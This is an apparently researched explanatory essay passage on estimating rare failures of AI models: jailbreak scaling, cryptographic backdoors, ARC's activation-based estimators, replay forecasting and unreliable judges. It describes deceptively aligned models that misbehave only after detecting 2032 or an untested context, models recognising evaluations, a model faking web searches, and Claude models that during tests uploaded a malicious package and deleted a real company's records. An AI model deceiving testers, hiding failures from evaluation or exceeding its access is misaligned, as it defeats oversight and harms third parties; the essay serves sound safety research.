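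Biroli suggests that the exponential drop appears because the benchmark has a finite number of requests. Once the attack has broken all but the hardest request, the chance that this last one remains unbroken falls exponentially with further attempts, as it would for any single request. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential drop began later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

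The same effect could account for what Halder and colleagues saw, since a stronger attack or a weaker model would use up the benchmark's requests in fewer attempts. But this doesn't rule out a real minimum chance of breaking. Running the same attack on a much larger set of requests could help tell the two explanations apart. The exponential should start at about the same number of attempts if there is a real minimum, and later if the benchmark is running out.

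Some forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. The table below compares four curves that all leave about 27% of requests unbroken after 100 attempts. The first row is the simulated case from SABER, and the other rows use illustrative settings. The last two columns assume that users make a million attempts at each request.

| Curve | Unbroken after 1,000 attempts | Unbroken after a million | Users break first, if the red team makes 1,000 | Red-team attempts needed to cut that to 1% |
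|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta law, α = 0.4 and β = 4 | 11% | 0.7% | 10% | 107,000 |
| Same exponent, but 5% of requests never break | 14% | 5.5% | 8% | 76,000 |
| Same exponent, with an exponential at μ = 0.001 | 4.3% | practically none | 4.3% | 2,200 |
| Log-normal, with a median θ of 3% | 6.4% | 0.0009% | 6.4% | 7,500 |

The log-normal curve and the Beta law agree to within about one percentage point at both 10 and 100 attempts, so testing each request 100 times would not clearly show which is right. By a million attempts, the shares of requests they predict will remain unbroken differ by a factor of almost 800. But on all four curves, if a red team stops at 1,000 attempts, users will be the first to break between 4% and 10% of the requests. A developer can therefore conclude that 1,000 attempts are too few without knowing which curve is right. The number that would be enough is much less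 certain, because the values in the last column range from about 2,000 to more than 100,000.

### Stronger attackers and expert time

All these curves describe an attacker who keeps using the same method. A better method can raise θ for many requests at once, which may help far more than extra attempts. Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with a second technique and cut the attempts needed to break 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

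The attacker's capability matters too. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a test of more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, in which the attackers imitated human red-teamers. After 25 attempts per request, success rose almost linearly with the attacker's capability and fell along an S-shaped curve as the target became more capable than the attacker. If this pattern continues, a red team that doesn't improve will find fewer failures in each new model, even if the models are no safer. Its amplification factor will fall, and a clean result will be weaker evidence than it was a year earlier. Users may also get access to better attacking models after release.

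However, greater capability alone does not make a model hard to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reports only a weak correlation between models' capability scores and their resistance to jailbreaks. Capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to developers' effort and investment. This is compatible with the results for pairs of models, because a capable target may be harder for a given attacker to jailbreak even if differences in investment matter more across commercial systems.

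Testers at the UK AI Security Institute are experts who change their approach as they learn, so they measure resistance in working time instead of attempts. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for some kinds of malicious request. According to Davies, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Protection can also be very uneven within a single model. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The Institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

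*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100 between models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

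Hours and dollars can't be converted into a value of N, because someone who spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak can reuse it with almost no extra time or money, or pass it on, and the next person may need only one attempt per request. The time or money needed to find a jailbreak can still deter attackers who would have to find one themselves. It doesn't prevent accidental failures, because a parent asking about fever medicine isn't trying to get past any safeguards.

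## Failures that search cannot find

An attack success rate counts only failures that somebody managed to trigger. Some failures may have triggers that nobody could find with any realistic amount of computing. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any text into a string of 256 zeros and ones. Computing a text's hash takes almost no time, but no known method of finding a text with a chosen hash is much better than trying texts at random, which would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

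The probability is nevertheless easy to estimate. SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that all 2²⁵⁶ outputs should be about equally likely, so a random text produces the chosen one with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁻⁷⁷. A tester can check this reasoning on an easier target, such as a hash that begins with 20 zero bits. About one text in a million should produce such a hash, and a few million trials will confirm that rate.

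None of the search methods described so far would help here. Every feasible search has an amplification factor of 1, so importance sampling would almost certainly return zero. Multilevel splitting would fail too, because a text whose hash is nearly right is no closer than any other text to one whose hash is exactly right.

So estimating a probability can be far easier than finding an example. But the estimate works only because cryptographers designed the function to have no usable pattern, so we can treat it as random. A language model learns many patterns in training, and the Alignment Research Center warns that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe. Even for the hash, the estimate is only an average. If exactly 2²⁵⁶ texts were possible, about 37% of the outputs would have no matching text. The true probability of each of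 those outputs would be zero, but the estimate would still be 2⁻²⁵⁶.

No user would encounter this failure by accident either. It becomes dangerous only if someone already knows the input that triggers it, or if the model itself can recognize that input.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Whoever trained a model is the person most likely to know about a failure that search cannot find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that pays a contractor to train a classifier, such as one that approves loans. A dishonest contractor can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision.

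One theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any classifier, but only when testers can't see inside it. The backdoored model changes its answer when the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If nobody can forge signatures, a tester who queries both the honest model and the backdoored one can't feasibly find a single input on which they differ.

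Another theorem covers testers who can see all the weights and training data, but it applies to a much simpler kind of network, whose first layer is random and in which the contractor trains only the rest. The contractor follows the normal procedure but draws the random weights from a subtly different distribution. Telling the resulting network apart from a normal one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

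This second theorem limits estimation as well as search. An estimator that reliably gave higher failure probabilities for backdoored networks would be a backdoor detector, so under the same assumption no fast estimator of this kind exists. The signature backdoor's failure probability is easier to estimate, because someone who reads the model's code may spot the signature check and work out how rarely a random input would pass it.

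Both theorems assume an attacker who plants the backdoor. They don't show that ordinary training creates backdoors, and the theorem about testers with full access doesn't cover language models.

### A model that waits for 2032

A model could hide a failure from a red team without cryptography. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) imagines a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. A red team could show it newspaper articles with changed dates, but an intelligent model would probably realise from other details that it was being tested. Researchers call a model that behaves well only while it believes it is in training "deceptively aligned".

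Mark Xu's proposal for the Alignment Research Center relies on the expectation that even a very careful model will sometimes make a mistake. A red team that doesn't know who will be president in 2032, or which companies will exist, can fill in those details of an article at random. Almost every combination will look wrong to the model, but some article in this wide distribution may convince it. The red team doesn't have to find that article if it can estimate the probability that an input from the distribution leads to catastrophe. It then rejects or retrains the model if the estimate is too high.

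Hilton describes how an estimator might detect that a catastrophe is possible by looking inside the model. For example, it might find three neurons that each check one detail and cause the catastrophic behaviour if all three are active at once, without finding what would activate any of them. A tester could even define the input distribution indirectly, for instance as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, although nobody could produce such an input.

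### What the proposal demands

The wider the distribution, the smaller the probabilities the estimator has to measure. Call the wide distribution V, and suppose it makes every input at least c times as likely as deployment does. Then

$$p_{\text{deployment}}\le\frac{p_V}{c}$$

If an article has twelve blanks and the red team fills each with one of ten options, the right combination comes up once in 10¹² tries, so c is about 10⁻¹². For a failure that must not happen even once in a billion queries, the target is a deployment probability below 10⁻¹¹. To show that this target is met, the estimator would have to bound p_V below 10⁻²³.

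Covering every input is much worse. Xu notes that a uniform distribution over all inputs must include the catastrophic ones if they exist, but those inputs might be highly unrealistic. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution over 1,000-token texts would give each text a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰.

At these probabilities, the definition of catastrophe has to be extremely strict. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10¹⁵, its false alarms will hide a real risk of 10⁻²³. Wu and Hilton say a model must never be able to meet the definition by accident. The medical model's overdose doesn't qualify, because an honest but imperfect model will sometimes get a dose wrong. The proposal suits elaborate harmful actions that a model would take only on purpose.

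Xu suggests using a weaker but trusted model as the judge. It could take much longer over each action than the stronger model did, question the stronger model about it, run experiments and flag anything it didn't understand. If this judge recognised only one catastrophe in a thousand, the estimate would be a thousand times too low but could still separate a deceptive model from a harmless one. But if the judge could never recognise some kind of catastrophe, and the deceptive model knew this, the model could choose that kind and the estimate would miss it entirely.

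The red team may also fail to think of the right blanks. A deceptive model might misbehave only once its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will eventually solve. Xu accepts that widening the distribution won't catch every such case, and hopes that future methods can use whatever information the model has about the inputs it will receive.

There is a more basic objection, which is that no fast method can accurately estimate the probability of an arbitrary event, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. Xu illustrates this with a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which rules out one of the eight possible settings of three true-or-false variables. A random setting satisfies one clause with probability 7/8, so for C clauses a natural estimate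 is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{C}$$

For 100 clauses this is about 1.6 in a million, which is exactly right when averaged over random formulas. But if training had built the formula so that every clause was true whenever the first variable was true, at least half of all inputs would cause a catastrophe. Xu's answer is that the training process contains information about how the formula was chosen, so an estimator that followed the training could use that information too, but this is an unproven hope about trained models.

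### Turning 65,536 samples into four billion

Wu and Hilton tried a simple estimator of this kind, which doesn't have to produce the failure even once. They call the general approach activation extrapolation, because it fits a distribution to a model's internal activity and extends it to events that the sample doesn't contain. Their main version is Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD. It estimates how often a small language model will output a chosen target token:

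1. Run the model on n random inputs. For each one, record the activations, the list of 512 numbers that the model is about to convert into logits.
2. Rescale and rotate the activations so that every coordinate has the same spread and no two are correlated. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Find the smallest change from the average activation that would make the model output the target. Its direction is d.
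4. Split each whitened activation into a part a that lies along d and a part b that contains everything else.
5. Combine the a from every input with the b from every input, including pairs from different inputs. This gives n² artificial activations.
6. Report the share of them for which the target has the highest logit.

With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but the computer doesn't have to check each one. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the computer can sort the a's once and then count how many fall inside the interval for each b. Nearly all the computing goes into the original 65,536 runs.

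Suppose the target appears only when a takes a value that occurs once in 10,000 inputs and b independently does the same. The true probability is then 10⁻⁸, and ordinary sampling would almost certainly find nothing in 65,536 runs. But each of the two rare values will occur about six or seven times in those runs. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, of which about 43 produce the target, so the estimated probability is also about 10⁻⁸.

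The gain from combining depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the event. If both are bell-curve variables and contribute equally, about 10⁴ runs are enough. Wu and Hilton calculate that if b counts twice as much as a, the number is p^(−5/9), or about 28,000. If the event depended on a alone, combining would add no information and the tester would need about 10⁸ runs.

QLD also cannot give a nonzero estimate below 1/n², where n is the number of inputs. For 65,536 inputs, that limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. To give an estimate as low as 10⁻²³, QLD would need more than 300 billion inputs.

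### Uncorrelated is not independent

Step 5 assumes that a and b are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Correlation measures only the linear relationship between two quantities, so uncorrelated quantities can still depend strongly on each other.

For example, suppose one input in 10,000 makes both a and b unusually large in magnitude, with each equally likely to be positive or negative regardless of the other. Their correlation is zero because the signs cancel out. If the target appears when both are large and positive, its true probability is a quarter of 1/10,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Each is large and positive once in 20,000 inputs, so QLD would multiply those two probabilities and give an estimate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 10,000 times too low. Now suppose a and b are each large just as often, but never on the same input. The correlation and QLD's estimate are unchanged,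 but the target never appears.

QLD performed worse than input search in Wu and Hilton's tests. On the four-layer model, its average loss was 2.16, compared with 1.92 and 1.48 for the two search methods and 2.62 for giving every target the same best-fitting constant. Many more samples improved QLD, but its performance levelled off below that of the search methods. Wu and Hilton blame the independence assumption, because the effect of an uneven split would have shrunk as the sample grew. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's estimates on these models were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

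### Moving through activation space

Parulekar and Liu replace the recombination step with multilevel splitting, applied to activations instead of inputs. Their method is Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, or GA-AMLS:

1. Record and whiten 65,536 activations from ordinary inputs.
2. Choose a formula for how common each activation is. The default treats the coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve but makes extreme values more common.
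3. Start with 2,000 activations and score each by how far the target's logit is above the highest of the others. The score is negative until the model would output the target.
4. Apply splitting until the threshold reaches zero. Each round keeps about the top 40% of the activations and moves the copies by 900 small random steps that favour activations the formula considers common.

The method takes about 23 rounds for an event with a probability of one in a billion. Because activations are continuous, it can approach the target in small steps. This is difficult with text, where changing one word can have a large effect. But some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

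The result also depends heavily on the formula in step 2. Parulekar and Liu tried different versions on 12 target tokens with random hexadecimal strings as input, the hardest of the eight input distributions. One of the 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low with the default formula, compared with 11 with an ordinary bell curve. The formula barely mattered on the other two distributions they checked. A tester facing an unknown failure can't observe how common the most extreme activations are, so choosing a formula partly means guessing about the quantity the tester wants to measure.

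GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target, and three to seven times as long as the input searches.

### When an estimate of zero is the worst answer

Parulekar and Liu's loss for comparing methods that sometimes return zero is called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the version that treats rare and less rare events alike is

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

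The integral adds up a penalty for every probability t between the true value and the estimate. The penalty is largest near zero, and a larger α makes it rise more steeply there, so α sets how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. The small constant ε keeps the total finite when the estimate is zero.

With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high has the same loss as one ten times too low, about 3. An estimate of zero for a true probability of 10⁻⁹ has a loss of about 30. With α = 2, the loss is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's, except that it is about 3,000 instead of infinite for this estimate of zero.

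The choice of α reverses the ranking of the two activation methods. These are their average losses, where lower is better:

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS is more accurate overall but occasionally gives an estimate that is far too low. QLD tends to overestimate, so it avoids the heaviest penalties. The advantage of GA-AMLS at α = 1.5 is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the least reliable reference probabilities, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model, although it still did better on the rarest of the remaining targets.

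A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer QLD, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed catastrophe. For Xu's purpose, though, overestimating is also a problem. If an estimator gives 10⁻⁹ for both a harmless model and a deceptive one, the developer can't use it to tell them apart.

### Competing with sampling

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has mostly set language models aside to work on the theory of estimating a network's behaviour from its structure. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle. It holds that reasoning from a network's structure can estimate whatever running the network on random inputs can, at least as well and in about the same computing time.

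The estimator may need an explanation of that structure, which can be as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable to a human. To stop the explanation from simply stating the answer, the principle requires the estimator to handle a whole family of questions about the network. Let μ_c be the true average output for question c, σ_c² the variance of the outputs, and μ̂_c the estimate. With enough time for about N runs of the network, the estimator has to achieve

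$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(\hat\mu_c-\mu_c)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\sigma_c^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of N random samples.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term the Center hasn't formally defined. Suppose the estimator predicts from the explanation that a network's average output is 0, then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A mechanistic estimator should now return 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason to treat those 100 results as evidence about the other inputs. A pollster would instead conclude that the average is close to 1.

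For rare failures, matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough. If a failure has a probability p well below 1/N, the variance is about p and the inequality allows a squared error of p/N. An estimator that always outputs zero satisfies it, because its squared error is only p². The Alignment Research Center is betting that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because those have so much structure to exploit.

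An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so a stronger form of the conjecture says that an algorithm could build the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of training. Building the explanation during training could help with backdoors, which Hilton agrees an estimator might not find without being told where to look. But a company that receives only the finished network from a dishonest contractor wouldn't have the training record that this approach needs.

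### Results for random networks

The most developed result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying their inputs by a table of weights and applying a fixed function to each result. (This is a different Wu from the one who worked with Hilton.) The weights are random, the inputs follow a bell curve, and the task is to estimate the average output.

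The method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without ever running the network on an input. For instance, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The method tracks each layer's means, variances and covariances, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants gives a more accurate answer but takes more computing.

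For networks with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the time needed to reach a squared error of ε² grows as follows, where n is the number of neurons in each layer:

$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad\text{their method: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², and it covers only networks whose neurons use polynomial functions. In experiments, the networks had 256 neurons per layer and used the more common function that replaces negative values with zero. With two hidden layers, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four, it was 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

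They also tested the method on rare events, by estimating how often an output would exceed a high threshold. It used about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities of around two in a million, a hundred times too small to measure with that many samples, its typical error was under 30%. It beat the alternatives for probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

### The distance to language models

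*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of this work, compares the goal to a proof by induction and calls untrained networks part of the "base case". The next step is to follow a network through training, which nobody has yet done in general. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. Its later work, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, again covers problems without learned weights.

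Training can create connections between distant parts of a network, which cause errors in estimators that model one layer at a time. Xu gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes the same function again in the next layer, and compares the two answers, which always agree. A layer-by-layer estimator doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time. If disagreement were the catastrophe, the estimated risk would be 50% even though the true risk is zero.

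The experiments on actual language models also test much simpler conditions than commercial systems face. QLD and GA-AMLS have results only on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which uses tiny models, artificial inputs and single-token failures. A commercial model reads real documents, writes thousands of tokens and may run programs. Hilton says that an estimator would have to handle all of this, including the behaviour of a Python interpreter that the model calls, and agrees that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

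## Unrepresentative tests and unreliable judges

Suppose a developer has measured the probability of a failure exactly, at 10⁻⁹ per query on test traffic, and so expects it to occur once in a billion deployment queries. Then customers adopt the model for a new use in which the failure's probability is 10⁻⁵. If all billion queries come from the new use, the failure will occur about 10,000 times, and if only 1% do, it will still occur about 100 times.

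Distribution shift can also make users more likely to trigger a failure before the red team does. The amplification factor, A, is the chance that a red-team query triggers the failure divided by the chance that a deployment query does, so it falls when deployment queries become riskier. If A was 370,000 on the old traffic, it is 37 on traffic that is 10,000 times as likely to trigger the failure. With 100,000 red-team queries and a billion deployment queries, r drops from 37 to 0.0037.

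The red team will still find the failure in this example, because it can expect to trigger the failure 37 times whatever users do. The shift is dangerous because of failures that used to be too rare to matter. The red team has a 69% chance of missing a failure with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ on the old traffic, but that failure has only a 1% chance of ever occurring in use, so its chance of escape is 0.7%. After the shift, users will trigger it about 100 times, and its chance of escape rises to 69%.

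A large test with no failures gives little reassurance about a use it barely covered. If only 100 of the 100,000 test queries resemble that use, the rule of three puts the failure probability there below 3%, which allows up to 30 million failures in a billion queries.

### A shift caused by wording alone

A 10,000-fold difference doesn't require a new industry or product. Harmless rewording can be enough, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found by wording each harmful request in 25 other ways. These are the estimated probabilities of a harmful answer for two of the requests, first in the original wording and then in the riskiest rewording:

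| Model | Demeaning someone because of their gender | Spreading xenophobic attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² → 0.0015 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ → 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ → 0.0014 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ → 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 → 0.14 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ → 0.45 |

The smallest numbers are very uncertain, and the highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high. But a probability of 0.28 is easy to check with a few dozen answers, so estimation errors can't explain differences this large.

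The risk in deployment depends on the average over the wordings people use, and one risky wording can dominate that average. If people used all 25 rewordings of Llama's first request equally often, the average would be at least 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 400 times the figure for the original wording. A developer could use a model to generate more rewordings, but they may not resemble the ones the public uses.

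### Replaying real conversations

A more direct remedy is to test the new model on what users have already written. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then measures the share of replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare the two rates.

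The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release. They reconstructed forecasts for earlier models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

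OpenAI's existing tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a misbehavior rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for those prompts. Replay also gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 categories than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, but it was no better on average. Its advantage was clearer in the categories that changed most, where its forecast was better in 8 of 11 comparisons. Developers most need forecasts for those categories, though nobody knows beforehand which they will be.

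The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Since the conversations and the model now matched those in deployment, any remaining error had to come from differences between the test system and the real one. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

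This is good evidence that what people ask ChatGPT usually changes little, for these purposes, from one release to the next. It isn't evidence against the 10,000-fold jump in the opening example, because the researchers designed their search for new kinds of misbehaviour to detect those occurring at least three times in 100,000 replies. A failure that rose from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ would still be below that threshold, although it would occur 10,000 times in a billion queries.

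The forecasts also apply only to part of OpenAI's traffic. The sample left out business customers, software developers' use of the models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. An outside tester has even less data. When the researchers replayed conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, the public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still accurate enough to be useful for common failures.

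Replay doesn't solve the problem of rarity, because replayed queries are no more likely than users' queries to cause a failure. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at a failure rate of about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for this, which is importance sampling with real queries.

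### Users who adapt and tools that change

A user in a replayed conversation can't react to the new model. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the request, and someone who gets unusually good medical advice may ask a harder question. Suppose one wording in 25 is risky. A user who tries five different wordings has a 20% chance of using the risky one, compared with 4% for a user who asks once. A replay that stops after one reply includes only the rewordings that users wrote in response to an older model.

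Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But they were forecasting misbehaviour common enough to measure, and rare failures may depend more on persistence. They also found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may be partly responsible. Their best remedy was to sample the most recent traffic available. This won't help when a new ability attracts requests that nobody made before, and they warn against treating their results as evidence about such a change.

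Tool use also makes realistic testing difficult. An agent that writes code might take hundreds of actions, and each result depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed by the time of the test. The developer can't safely test an unreleased model on live systems, because the model could cause the damage the test was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees. The imitator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. A third model then tried to pick the real run from a real and a simulated one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50%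 would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Since the researchers had improved the imitator over eight rounds using this kind of check, a different model might still be able to tell them apart.

### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replay is that the conversations don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests often had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions.

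To see how much this could matter, suppose a model never misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises a share d_test of the tests and mistakes a share d_use of real queries for tests, then

$$\frac{\text{measured failure rate}}{\text{true failure rate}}=\frac{1-d_{\text{test}}}{1-d_{\text{use}}}$$

If a model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5.4% of real queries for tests, the measured failure rate is about 95 times too low. With replay, the model takes almost equal shares of tests and real queries to be tests, so the error nearly disappears. These estimates assume the worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested, or behave differently, when nobody asks.

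The formula also assumes that the model recognises dangerous tests no more often than harmless ones. The model imagined earlier, which behaves well until 2032, would pass any replay because every replayed conversation comes from the past.

Some models act on the suspicion that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, so a reader can't correct the audit's results. The developer could rely on the other 57% of transcripts if they were a fair sample of risky situations,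 but they are no help if the model recognises exactly the situations in which it would otherwise misbehave.

### When almost every alarm is false

Even a representative test gives the wrong answer if the judge makes mistakes more often than the model fails. Suppose one output in a million is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful output but also wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. Out of 100 million outputs, it will flag about 10,100, and about 10,000 of those (99%) will be harmless.

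In general, if the judge catches a share s of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

$$P(\text{flag})=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

Here the result is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about 100 times the true failure probability. The flag rate is also almost useless for telling whether a new model is safer. If the developer makes harmful outputs ten times rarer, the number of alarms drops only from 10,100 to 10,010. Distinguishing that difference from chance would take roughly a billion outputs from each model.

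Importance sampling doesn't improve the estimate. If testers sample from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful outputs 1% of the time, most of the alarms are genuine, which makes them easier to review. But the importance weights then convert the result back to the original model's alarm rate, which includes false alarms, so the estimate is again about 10⁻⁴.

Having a second judge check the alarms can help. If it wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 100, about 100 genuine alarms and 100 false ones will remain, few enough for people to read. This assumes that the same outputs don't fool both judges, which is doubtful if they are similar language models.

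Reviewing flagged outputs can't reveal the harmful ones that the judge missed. If the judge misses half of them, one unflagged output in two million is harmful, and a reviewer would have to read about six million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A developer can more easily mix known harmful outputs into the outputs the judge checks and count how many it flags, but the count applies only to kinds of harm the developer already knows about.

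Judge error also limits what replay can prove. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release. If a grader makes the same mistakes both times, the forecast can closely match the later result even when most of the grader's flags are wrong. OpenAI had validated these graders in earlier work, but a match between the forecast and the later result is not further evidence that they are accurate.

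### From 100% to 50% by changing the judge

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests in their original wording and sampled 100 answers to each. One judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrases from a list of refusals, and it found at least one harmful answer for 100% of the requests. The figure was 50% with a second judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

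Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so they contained neither a refusal nor harmful information. With 100 answers to each request, the judge had 100 chances to make this mistake.

The researchers also tested eight attacks on three models. One family of attacks had the highest success rate (96.0%) according to the refusal-phrase judge and the lowest (2.7%) according to the language-model judge. Thirty-one of the 50 final answers from one model repeated the request in English instead of answering it.

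The lower number is not necessarily right. A third judge, trained on human preferences between answers, gave this family 62.7%. It gave another attack 0%, while the language-model judge gave that attack 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which judge was right about each answer. They also found that changing how many answers and searches each attack was allowed could reverse a ranking. On one model, an attack that had led another by 32 percentage points trailed it by 50 after such a change.

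The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the saved answers, then measure each judge's false alarms and misses against those labels. When a test keeps only the answers the judge rates best out of many, people must also check answers selected this way, because the selection favours answers that fool the judge.

### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was misconfigured and connected to the internet.

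In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because they had the same name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic regularly runs these tests before release, so in one sense testing produced the failure before customers encountered it. But the tests themselves caused the harm, and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The fourth, from January, was discovered only in August because the first search had missed some transcripts. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

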